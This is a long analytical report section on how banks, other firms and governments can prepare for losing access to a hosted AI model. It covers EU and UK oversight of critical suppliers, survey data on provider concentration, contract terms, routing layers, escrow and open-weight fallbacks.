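The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers and most other financial firms. It also covers their suppliers of information and communications technology, which would include a company that sells access to a hosted model. But a bank that runs its own copy of an open-weight model may have no ongoing model supplier to report.

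Each firm must keep a register of its ICT contracts. If a service supports a "critical or important function", the register must also list the subcontractors that the service really depends on. The bank's register should therefore list the shared model under the fraud-detection vendor, provided the vendor discloses it. It might not list the model under the customer-service assistant, because the bank may not consider that function critical.

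For critical functions, the firm also grades how easily it could replace the supplier, on a four-step scale from "not substitutable" to "easily substitutable". It records whether it has an exit plan, whether it could do the work itself and whether it has identified another supplier. The grade is the firm's own judgement, and a firm that has never tried to switch may be too optimistic.

DORA also requires every ICT contract to set notice periods for termination and explain how the firm gets its data back if the supplier closes or stops the service. For critical functions, the contract must include inspection rights and a transition period during which the supplier keeps working while the firm moves elsewhere. A bank whose contract for a critical function let AWS terminate immediately at its own choice, as Parler's did, would probably be breaking the law.

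DORA requires an exit plan for the same functions. The bank has to be able to leave a supplier without disrupting its business, breaking other rules or giving its customers a worse service. The plan has to cover a supplier's failure as well as the bank's own decision to leave. The bank must identify alternatives, plan the move, test the plan and review it regularly, but DORA doesn't explicitly require a test to include switching suppliers.

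### Which suppliers the regulators oversee

The registers also help regulators find suppliers that many firms share. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains how the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets used them. They assessed each supplier's importance to the financial system, its role in critical functions and how easily firms could replace it. Suppliers then had six weeks to object, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*

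On 18 November 2025 the authorities designated 19 companies as critical. The list includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM and Bloomberg, along with data-centre and network companies, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

European overseers can still examine some AI services, because Google sells Gemini through its cloud and other designated companies host models from specialist developers. They can ask AWS how it keeps Bedrock running. They have no such authority over Anthropic, even though Anthropic can remove a model from Bedrock.

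That may change. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight work, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining the framework. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at the conference thought specialist developers were likely to meet the criteria in future but gave no timetable. A company might welcome designation if that reassured cautious banks.

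Britain has a separate regime for what it calls *critical third parties*. It was created after the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee concluded in 2021 that reliance on a few cloud and other providers could threaten financial stability (HM Treasury, 2024). The Treasury decides which companies to designate. The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) then jointly oversee those companies' critical services.

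The first four designations, of AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, took effect on 13 July 2026 (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026). None of the nine is a specialist AI developer.

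In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee said the Treasury must designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. By early December the Treasury had designated only cloud providers. The committee also accused regulators of a "wait and see" approach to AI. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, rejected the charge in her *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026).

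A designated company has to submit an annual self-assessment, report serious incidents and test how its services would cope with severe disruption. The British rules also require it to prepare for the end of a service, including an orderly transfer to another supplier. These duties would be useful if they applied to an AI provider, because it would have to plan, before any dispute began, how its customers could leave.

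| | EU | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates | Three European Supervisory Authorities | The Treasury |
| Companies designated | 19, in November 2025 | 4 in July and 5 in November 2026 |
| Specialist AI developers | None | None |
| Powers over the provider | Information requests, inspections, recommendations | Binding rules and directions |
| Last resort | National supervisors can make firms stop using a service | Regulators can restrict or prohibit the provider's services to firms |

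Under both regimes, banks remain responsible for managing their own suppliers. A bank can't excuse a poor exit plan by pointing out that regulators were inspecting the supplier.

### What the surveys count

The Bank of England and the FCA surveyed financial firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), and 75% of those that replied were using AI. Outside companies supplied a third of the AI uses, up from 17% in 2022, according to Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI*. The three most-named companies in each category made up 73% of the cloud providers that firms reported, 44% of the model providers and 33% of the data providers, according to CMS's *BoE/FCA*.

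The 44% is the top three companies' share of all the model providers that firms named. If 100 firms each named two providers, those three companies would account for 88 of the 200 names. The figure doesn't measure how much firms use each provider's models, or how many firms would have to stop a service without them. Firms rated only 16% of their AI uses as highly important, so losing some of the others would be only an inconvenience.

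The figure could also understate concentration. A bank may name the three vendors it pays, and the survey would then record three suppliers even if all three use the same model. If another 15% of the names belonged to vendors reselling models from the top three companies, those companies' true share would be 59%. The figure can also overstate concentration, since a bank might name AWS as its provider while using models from several developers through Bedrock.

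Asking banks more questions won't entirely solve this, because they may not know the answers. In the same survey, 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, largely because other companies had built the models. A vendor may also change models without telling its customers, or switch to another model when the usual one is busy, so a bank's answer could become wrong within a month.

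The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among major economies, has been asking for better data. Its 2024 report, *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, listed dependence on third parties and the concentration of providers among the main weaknesses, along with cyberattacks, unreliable models and firms trading in the same way. In October 2025 its *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* found that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring. They lacked common definitions and comparable data, and struggled to judge how critical an AI service was.

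For a sudden withdrawal, the most useful missing number is how many days each bank would need to replace a model. In the formula near the start of this report, that number determined whether an off switch was worth having. DORA's registers contain a grade instead, which can't be used in the formula because "highly complex" might mean three weeks at one bank and a year at another.

A newer European Central Bank (ECB) paper, of 18 November 2026, has the same difficulty. It drew on several surveys of AI use but warned that their definitions and questions differed too much for direct comparison, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). The paper found that firms can share a risk even when they use the same technology for different tasks, as in the case of the bank with three vendors. It recommended that firms map their dependence on AI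 and cloud companies, as Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA* reports.

A map of a bank's suppliers would leave out its borrowers, which may also depend on AI providers. A bank that uses no AI might have lent money to 200 small companies whose products all depend on one hosted model. If the provider withdrew the model for a month, some of those companies might miss their repayments. The bank's own register would not show this risk, because none of the companies is a supplier.

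British data should improve. The Bank and FCA scheduled a fourth survey for 2026, and the AI Consortium, a public-private group, is due to report on reliance on a few model providers, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026). Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* explains that from 2027 firms will also have to give regulators more detail about the third parties they rely on.

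### Whether a few large suppliers are safer

Relying on a few large companies could still be safer if their systems fail less often than the ones they replace. Banks' own record is unimpressive. Nine large British banks and building societies reported to the Treasury Committee 158 incidents that occurred between January 2023 and February 2025. These caused at least 803 hours of disruption, or about five hours per incident and 89 hours per institution. Some of the failures came from suppliers, and others came from the banks' own software or botched changes to it.

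European incident data also suggest that suppliers often do not cause the failures. Third parties caused about a third of the ICT failures in the first annual report under DORA (Walker, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*, 2026). The ECB attributes about one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks to third parties (EconoTimes, *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks*, 2026).

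Denis Beau of the Banque de France gave a much higher figure at the Paris conference, saying that outside providers were directly or indirectly involved in 60% of the serious incidents that French firms reported, according to První zprávy's *Evropské banky v zajetí amerických technologií. Pomůže regulace?* (2026). The three figures cover different kinds of incidents in different places, so they may all be right. Beau's could be higher largely because it includes indirect involvement. None of the figures measures reliability, which would require knowing how much work suppliers did as well as how often they failed.

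A more reliable supplier can still make the financial system more fragile. Suppose ten banks each run their own system, each down on 1% of days. Together they lose 36.5 bank-days a year, almost never all at once. If they move to a shared supplier that is down on only 0.2% of days, they lose 7.3 bank-days a year. The average customer is much better off, but all ten banks now fail together on about three days every four years.

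Real outages have followed this pattern. On 20 October 2025, a fault at AWS data centres in Virginia disrupted services around the world for much of the day, including those of Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland in Britain. Google Cloud had an outage in October 2026, and Microsoft had one in November.

Using several AI providers may give less protection than it appears to. On the day the EU published its list of critical suppliers, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries and protects web traffic, made both ChatGPT and Claude unavailable to many users. A bank using one model from OpenAI and another from Anthropic could have lost access to both. Cloudflare is not on the European or the British list.

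An outage at a large provider can also cause smaller ones to fail. On 4 June 2024, Claude and the AI search service Perplexity went down within hours of a ChatGPT outage. TechCrunch suggested that users switching from ChatGPT might have overloaded them, though neither company confirmed it.

Outage records are a poor guide to the risk that a provider will deliberately withdraw a model. Fable 5 was working normally on the day Anthropic disabled it. A bank that had chosen its provider for its excellent uptime would have lost access when everyone else did.

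### An exit plan with hours of notice

Two days after the June suspension, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared it to the 2008 financial crisis and said it showed the danger of relying too heavily on a few models, according to *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis* (Stan, 2026). Carney had been governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, so supervisors took his opinion seriously.

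The parallel is good in one respect, because banks that thought they had spread their risks before 2008 turned out to depend on the same American mortgages. But those banks lost money they could not recover, while a bank that loses access to a model can return to a slower method if it still has the staff and software. The June suspension, which affected models that were three days old, is not known to have caused any bank serious trouble.

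DORA would face a harder test if a provider withdrew a model that banks had used for a year. Most of its protections depend on the supplier being willing and able to help the customer leave. They would suit a dispute like the one between OpenAI and Cursor, where the customer had 76 days. They would also have helped a bank in Windsurf's position, because a transition period would have obliged the provider to continue service for longer than five days.

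A government order, however, can prevent a provider from honouring a transition period. In June, the shutdown came less than five hours after the directive, and Anthropic would have risked prosecution if it had given foreign customers more time. Contracts also commonly excuse a company from obligations that the law forbids it to meet. Even if a bank later won compensation, that would not have helped it screen payments that weekend.

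In its guidance, the PRA expects banks to prepare for both a planned exit from a supplier and a *stressed exit*, which follows the supplier's failure or insolvency. British firms must also set an *impact tolerance* for each important service, meaning the most disruption the service could suffer before causing intolerable harm. They must stay within that limit in severe but plausible circumstances.

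Suppose a bank can tolerate two days without automatic fraud screening but needs ten days to test a new model, so its exit plan leaves a gap of eight days. To fill it, the bank could bring back its old rule-based software, have staff check the riskiest payments by hand or delay some payments. These are continuity measures, which DORA also requires, and after a sudden withdrawal they matter more than the exit plan. The exit plan becomes useful around the third day, when the bank has to decide what will replace the model permanently.

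Supervisors have not published a test of how banks would cope with losing access to a hosted AI model. The ECB's 2024 cyber stress test asked 109 banks how they would recover if an attack had damaged the databases behind their main systems. That exercise mainly tests whether a bank can restore something it owns, but a bank can't restore a hosted model from a backup because it never had the weights. The Treasury Committee has asked British regulators for stress tests designed for AI, and the overnight loss of a widely used model would be an obvious scenario.

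Such an exercise would be most informative if many banks took part at once. Only the supervisor sees every bank's plan and is therefore well placed to notice if they all rely on the same second provider.

### When the provider's own government gives the order

Designating Anthropic or OpenAI as a critical provider under DORA would not allow a European supervisor to overrule Washington. The overseer of a critical provider issues recommendations, and the provider has 60 days to say whether it will follow them. The controls on Fable 5 lasted less than a third of that time. The overseer can impose daily penalties of up to 1% of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months, for offences such as withholding information or obstructing an inspection, but not for declining a recommendation.

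British regulators can give a critical third party a binding direction. If complying would be a crime in the United States, an American company would probably disobey the direction, because the US government could imprison its executives.

Having a local company to regulate helps supervisors only a little. The EU and British lists include several European subsidiaries of American groups, and DORA bars financial firms from using a critical provider based outside the EU unless it sets up an EU subsidiary within a year of designation. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited. A subsidiary in Dublin can answer questions and pay penalties, but it can't keep a model running if its American parent holds the weights and shuts down the endpoint.

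Finance has already had a case of this kind. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, the EU objected, and its law forbade European companies to comply with them. SWIFT, the Belgian payment-messaging company that central banks oversee, nevertheless suspended several Iranian banks that November, saying it was protecting the stability of the financial system. An American AI company would have less room to resist US sanctions than SWIFT had.

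As a last resort, national authorities in Europe can require financial firms to suspend or stop using a critical provider until it deals with a risk. They have no matching power to make a provider continue its service. If Anthropic were designated a critical provider, a European bank could lose Claude on its own supervisor's orders as well as the US government's, though the European procedure would probably give the bank more time to prepare.

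## What customers do to protect themselves against withdrawal

EU law requires banks to prepare exit plans, but most other customers decide for themselves how much protection to buy. Negotiating a better contract may take some hard bargaining but little money, while running a large model on the customer's own chips can cost more than the outage it is meant to prevent.

### Contract terms and the value of notice

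A notice period gives little protection if another clause lets the provider suspend service immediately, as Parler discovered. A customer can ask the provider to limit immediate suspension to serious safety or legal problems, and to suspend only the users who caused them. Cursor's contract let OpenAI end it after a change of owner. A start-up that hopes to sell itself could ask for six months of continued supply after a sale, or for a change-of-owner clause that applies only if the buyer is a named competitor. Providers are more likely to agree to these terms for a large customer than for a small one.

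Longer notice seems to help customers switch in time. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched GitHub for changes that moved software off models retired by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and compared their dates with the official shutdown dates. After correcting for mislabelled cases, Kim estimates that developers made 82% of these changes after the shutdown. The figure was 89% for Anthropic's models, which came with 60 to 114 days' notice, and 13% for OpenAI's Assistants API, which came with a year's.

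Kim's estimate of the effect implies that extending the notice from 60 to 180 days would lower the share of late changes from 89% to about 65%. But OpenAI gave 183 days' notice for one preview model, and 97% of the changes were still late. Moving off the Assistants API also meant rewriting code, which may have made developers plan earlier.

In a sample checked by hand, 40% of the genuine late changes repaired a product in use, and 45% were planned changes that mentioned no failure. Only 27% of the late fixes came within a month of the shutdown, so the ten days assumed in this account's formula may be optimistic for small developers. A bank would probably react faster, since many public GitHub projects have nobody on call.

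Customers can get more notice without negotiating by avoiding preview models, though they then wait longer for new features. According to Kim, OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models but as little as two weeks for previews. Anthropic promises at least 60 days for models it has released publicly.

### The right to leave under the EU Data Act

The EU's Data Act also gives cloud customers some rights to switch providers. Since September 2025, they have been able to leave a provider on two months' notice and move their data and other digital assets within 30 days, according to The Next Web. From January 2027, the old provider won't be able to charge for the switch.

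Nobody has ruled on whether API access to a model counts as a cloud service under the Act, though the definition is broad. If it does, a customer could take its prompts and records but not the model, because the right to export data excludes the provider's trade secrets.

If OpenAI had cut off Cursor, the Act would not have required it to keep supplying the models, even temporarily, because the switching rules protect only customers who choose to leave. The rules could have helped indirectly by making it cheaper for customers to move some of their work elsewhere before any dispute began.

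### Fixed versions, routing layers and separate accounts

A customer can often request a *fixed version* of a model, usually identified by its release date, so that the provider's updates don't change how the customer's product behaves. Earlier test results then stay valid until the provider retires that version. Kim's coders blamed a fixed version for the problem in 6 of 118 genuine changes, so the risk is real but uncommon.

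A *routing layer* is software that sits between a product and several model providers. It converts each request into the format the chosen provider requires. If that provider returns an error or takes too long, the layer sends the request to the next provider on its list. During a short outage, this can restore service in seconds, provided the second model can do the job.

Only 3% of the changes Kim studied were in software that already had such a layer, and 70% of those were late, compared with 72% of the changes in software without one. Developers added a median of 20 lines in software with a layer and 8 in software without one, although Kim concludes that a layer makes the repair smaller. Products with a layer may be more complicated. A routing service run by another company is also one more supplier that can fail or close the customer's account.

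People who use a model through someone else's product can sometimes connect their own account with the model's provider. Windsurf users with Anthropic accounts kept access to Claude this way when Windsurf lost most of its direct capacity. Users who do this pay the provider separately and manage another API key. A separate account helps in a dispute between the provider and the product's maker, but not if the provider retires the model.

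### How hard it is to change models

Changing the address to which a program sends requests is easy. The rest of the work depends on what the program does, as Kim's medians show:

| Kind of application | Files changed | Lines added |
|---|---|---|
| Sends prompts only | 2 | 6 |
| Uses tools or acts as an agent | 5 | 63 |
| Searches documents for its answers | 7 | 155 |
| Uses a fine-tuned model | 14 | 693 |

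Fine-tuned models take the most work to replace because the customer's extra training doesn't carry over to a new model. In 94% of all changes, developers had to edit the program because they had written the model's name into the code instead of a settings file.

About 8% of the genuine changes in the checked sample involved software that hid the failure by turning the provider's error message into what looked like a normal result. After one app lost its model, it identified every dog as a golden retriever. A customer can't switch quickly if nobody notices that the model is gone, so an alarm is a cheap and useful protection.

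Customers put most of their effort into finding out whether a new model is good enough. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a system that answers questions for call-centre staff. The system handles 5.3 million chats a month, and Verint has to replace a retiring model about once a year.

The team started with 11 models that had passed internal checks on privacy, licensing, cost and other matters. It dropped OpenAI's two gpt-oss models because they couldn't reliably produce the format the product needed. Three others weren't clearly more accurate than the old model, and a sixth was too slow. Of the remaining five, Claude 4.5 Haiku gave the best answers, but it was expensive and unavailable in three of the four non-US regions the team compared. Verint needed two models to replace the old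 one, and chose Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-32B for most work and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for requests involving files.

To compare accuracy, three people graded 146 answers by hand. The team used these grades to estimate its automatic grader's error rate, then adjusted for it when grading the rest. Much of this work can be reused, but a company that waits until a shutdown to start it will be too late.

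Studies disagree about how well prompts carry over between models. Verint's old prompt worked surprisingly well on the new models, and several attempts to adapt it brought no clear improvement. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports more difficulty with Tursio, an application built on GPT-4. Newer models needed more explicit instructions, and prompts of a few lines grew to a page. The results may differ because Verint's prompt already contained strict rules, whereas Tursio's prompts relied on GPT-4 to infer what they left unstated, but each study covers only one company.

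There appears to be no official count of firms that use several AI providers or have rehearsed a switch. Kim's figures are a partial substitute. Among changes that named the new model, 8% moved to a different provider and another 16% added a second one. Developers did not become more punctual with experience. In 85 projects that went through at least two retirements, 73% of the changes were late the first time and the same share afterwards.

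A rehearsal can be worth paying for. The invented customer in the earlier formula loses $50,000 a day, so switching in one day instead of ten saves it $450,000. If a sudden withdrawal happens once in ten years, the saving averages $45,000 a year, which would be a reasonable limit on yearly spending to keep a second model ready for this purpose. A company like Verint, which has to test replacements every year anyway, could keep the runner-up ready for much less.

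### Escrow

In *software escrow*, an independent agent holds a copy of a supplier's code and releases it to the customer if an agreed event occurs, usually the supplier's bankruptcy. For an AI model, the deposit would have to include the weights and the software that runs them. The customer would pay the agent, test that the deposit works and arrange hardware to run it.

A leading provider has good reason to refuse to place its model weights in escrow, because they are its most valuable asset and it couldn't withdraw a copy once the escrow agent released it. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its retired models, but that doesn't give customers a right to use them. Escrow is more realistic with a small vendor that needs to reassure buyers. Embodied gave customers similar protection when it released software that let families run a server for their Moxie robots.

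Escrow would not have helped foreign customers in June 2026, because the escrow agent would probably also have broken the law by giving them Fable 5's weights without a US licence.

### An open-weight model as a fallback

The best open-weight model was about three months behind the best hosted models in late 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared them using an index that combines several tests. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading hosted model, Fable 5.2, scored 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. These figures exclude any stronger models that companies have not released.

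Other measurements give a similar or larger gap. Epoch AI, a research group, calculated an average gap of four months for the first part of 2026. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on private tests. Models may have seen the public questions during training, so the private tests are probably a better guide for a business with its own unusual documents.

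An average also hides large differences between tasks. According to Moonshot AI, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical computer work, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and just behind Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 66.4%. But PyTorchKR's *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, reports that it scored 31.5 on ProgramBench, which involves rebuilding entire programs, while a commercial model scored 65.0. Customers therefore need to test the fallback on their own work.

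The hardware for a model this large is expensive. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it should need similar machines. vLLM is a popular program for running models, and its guide *Kimi K3* calls for at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and several machines for business traffic. The cloud company Northflank says Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for such traffic. Hyperstack, which rents out chips, ran Kimi K3 on 32 older H100s for $64 an hour.

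At that price, keeping the model running all year would cost about $561,000, more than 12 times what the invented customer could expect to save. Renting the same chips for a ten-day emergency would cost about $15,400. Hyperstack's copy was answering requests 11 minutes after the software started. But a customer would need the weights and a working setup ready, and might find no chips to rent if many others were looking on the same day.

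A smaller model is often enough. Kimi K2.6 runs on eight H100 or H200 chips in compressed form, according to GMI Cloud's *Which GPU Clouds Support Kimi K2 and the Latest Open-Source LLMs?* (2026). Qwen3-32B, which Verint chose on its merits, has weights of about 64 gigabytes at ordinary precision and just fits on one H100. A hospital could use a model of that size to sort messages while staff handled the harder cases.

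Customers who rent an open-weight model also get some protection, because several companies may host the same model. GMI Cloud, which sells such hosting, counted nine companies offering Kimi K2.6 in June 2026. Switching hosts takes much less testing than switching models, although hosts may compress the weights differently, which can slightly change the model's answers.

### Which protections fail together

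The table shows what each protection does in each kind of loss. The second hosted model comes from a different provider in the same country, and the local model is an open-weight copy on the customer's own chips.

| Protection | Outage | Price or policy change | Retirement | Rival buys the customer or its supplier | Order against one model | Order against all models from one country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
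| Notice and ownership terms | No | Yes, during the contract | More time | More time | No | No |
| Fixed version | No | Changes in behaviour only | No | No | No | No |
| Routing layer | With a second model | With a second model | With a second model | With a second model | With a second model | With a foreign or local model |
| Tested second hosted model | Usually | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes | No |
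| Own account with the provider | If the intermediary fails | If the intermediary changes terms | No | If the intermediary loses access | No | No |
| Escrow | No | No | If the contract allows release | If the contract allows release | Probably not | Probably not |
| Local open-weight model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for existing copies |

A company with a good contract, a fixed version, its own account and an escrow agreement could still lose its model within hours of a government order, because all four depend on what the provider may lawfully do. Adding a second American provider would help against an order like the one in June, which covered two models from one company, but not against a ban on all American models.

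Two providers can also share a weak point that neither the customer nor the contract mentions. A Cloudflare fault, for example, affected both ChatGPT and Claude. A second provider may also run short of capacity if the first one's customers all switch to it at once. Kim counted 25 times as many fixes in the week after Anthropic shut down Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a typical week before. A customer can reduce the risk of a shortage by paying for reserved capacity, or by sending the second provider a small share of its normal work so that the account and the tests stay current.

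The local model comes out best in the table, but using it can still depend on other parties. A fallback on rented American servers could disappear along with the hosted models. A customer's own government could forbid the use of a Chinese model, and the customer would have to obey even though the file still worked. K3.1 Pro also comes under Moonshot's licence, so a business should check the terms before relying on it.

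### When the customer is a country

Governments face the same choices on a larger scale. The EU imports more than 80% of its digital services, infrastructure and intellectual property, mainly from the United States (Blancato, 2026, *EU Tech Sovereignty Package*). On 3 June 2026, nine days before Anthropic suspended Fable 5, the European Commission proposed a package of measures to reduce this dependence.

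The package aims for about €422 billion of investment over ten years, including €200 billion for data centres and €120 billion for chips. Most of this is money the Commission hopes to attract from others, according to Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026). Nolan's *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026) reports that the Commission hasn't settled how to finance the investment.

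One of the two proposed laws, the Cloud and AI Development Act, would set four levels of protection for cloud services that public bodies buy. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* describes the lowest level as requiring infrastructure in the EU and the highest as requiring control of the whole supply chain with no outside interference. Only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong sovereignty standard, according to Nolan.

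The law was still a proposal on 18 November, when the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) summarised the debate. Critics outside the EU consider it discriminatory, and some inside think it is too weak. Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion conclude in Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026) that it would probably preserve the status quo.

Putting servers in Europe doesn't remove a foreign provider's control. If Anthropic had run Fable 5 in Paris, it would still have had to obey the American directive. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) makes the same point but accepts that local data centres could give France some leverage in negotiations. An air-gapped system that no foreign company can reach offers more protection, though the customer would still need new versions and replacement chips from abroad.

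The council wants Europe to develop its own leading models because it considers reliance on American or Chinese ones a serious vulnerability. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor quoted by Nolan, doubts that matching the largest American models is worth the cost if the gap is only a few percentage points. She favours smaller models that need less computing power and electricity.

Open weights offer a cheaper way to prepare for a sudden cut-off. A government could download K3.1 Pro and buy 64 H100 chips for about $1.6 million at the price used earlier, not counting the servers. That would be enough for some essential services but not for a whole country's hospitals and businesses. It also wouldn't help Europe in the long run if Moonshot and Amazon stopped publishing their best models. Domestic models are therefore easier to justify as insurance against falling behind over several years than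 as protection against a sudden cut-off.

### A fallback outside any safety recall

A local fallback model keeps working even if a foreign government or a provider tries to cut the customer off. It also keeps working after its publisher discovers a dangerous fault, and a model that sits unused for a year can easily miss the fix.

Automatic failover can also undo a safety withdrawal of the main model. Suppose a provider suspends Heron because of its chemical instructions, and customers' routing layers immediately send the same questions to an open-weight model with the same flaw. If customers responsible for half the harm did this, the safety value of the withdrawal in the earlier example would fall from $49 million a year to $24.5 million. This is realistic, since Kimi K2.7 could identify the same software vulnerabilities that helped get Fable 5 suspended.

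A provider can reduce this risk by giving customers the reason for a suspension in a form their software can read. The routing layer could then switch to the fallback automatically during an ordinary outage. After a safety withdrawal, it could block the affected kind of request until someone had tested the fallback for the same fault. Hospitals could continue with scheduling and other harmless work in the meantime.

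Customers who hold their own copy also have to do some of the provider's job. They need a record of where each copy runs, someone who checks for warnings from the publisher, and someone with authority to switch the model off. They could set an expiry date for the fallback, after which it won't start until staff retest or replace it. Unlike a vendor's licence check, this date would be under the customer's control, so they could extend it in an emergency.
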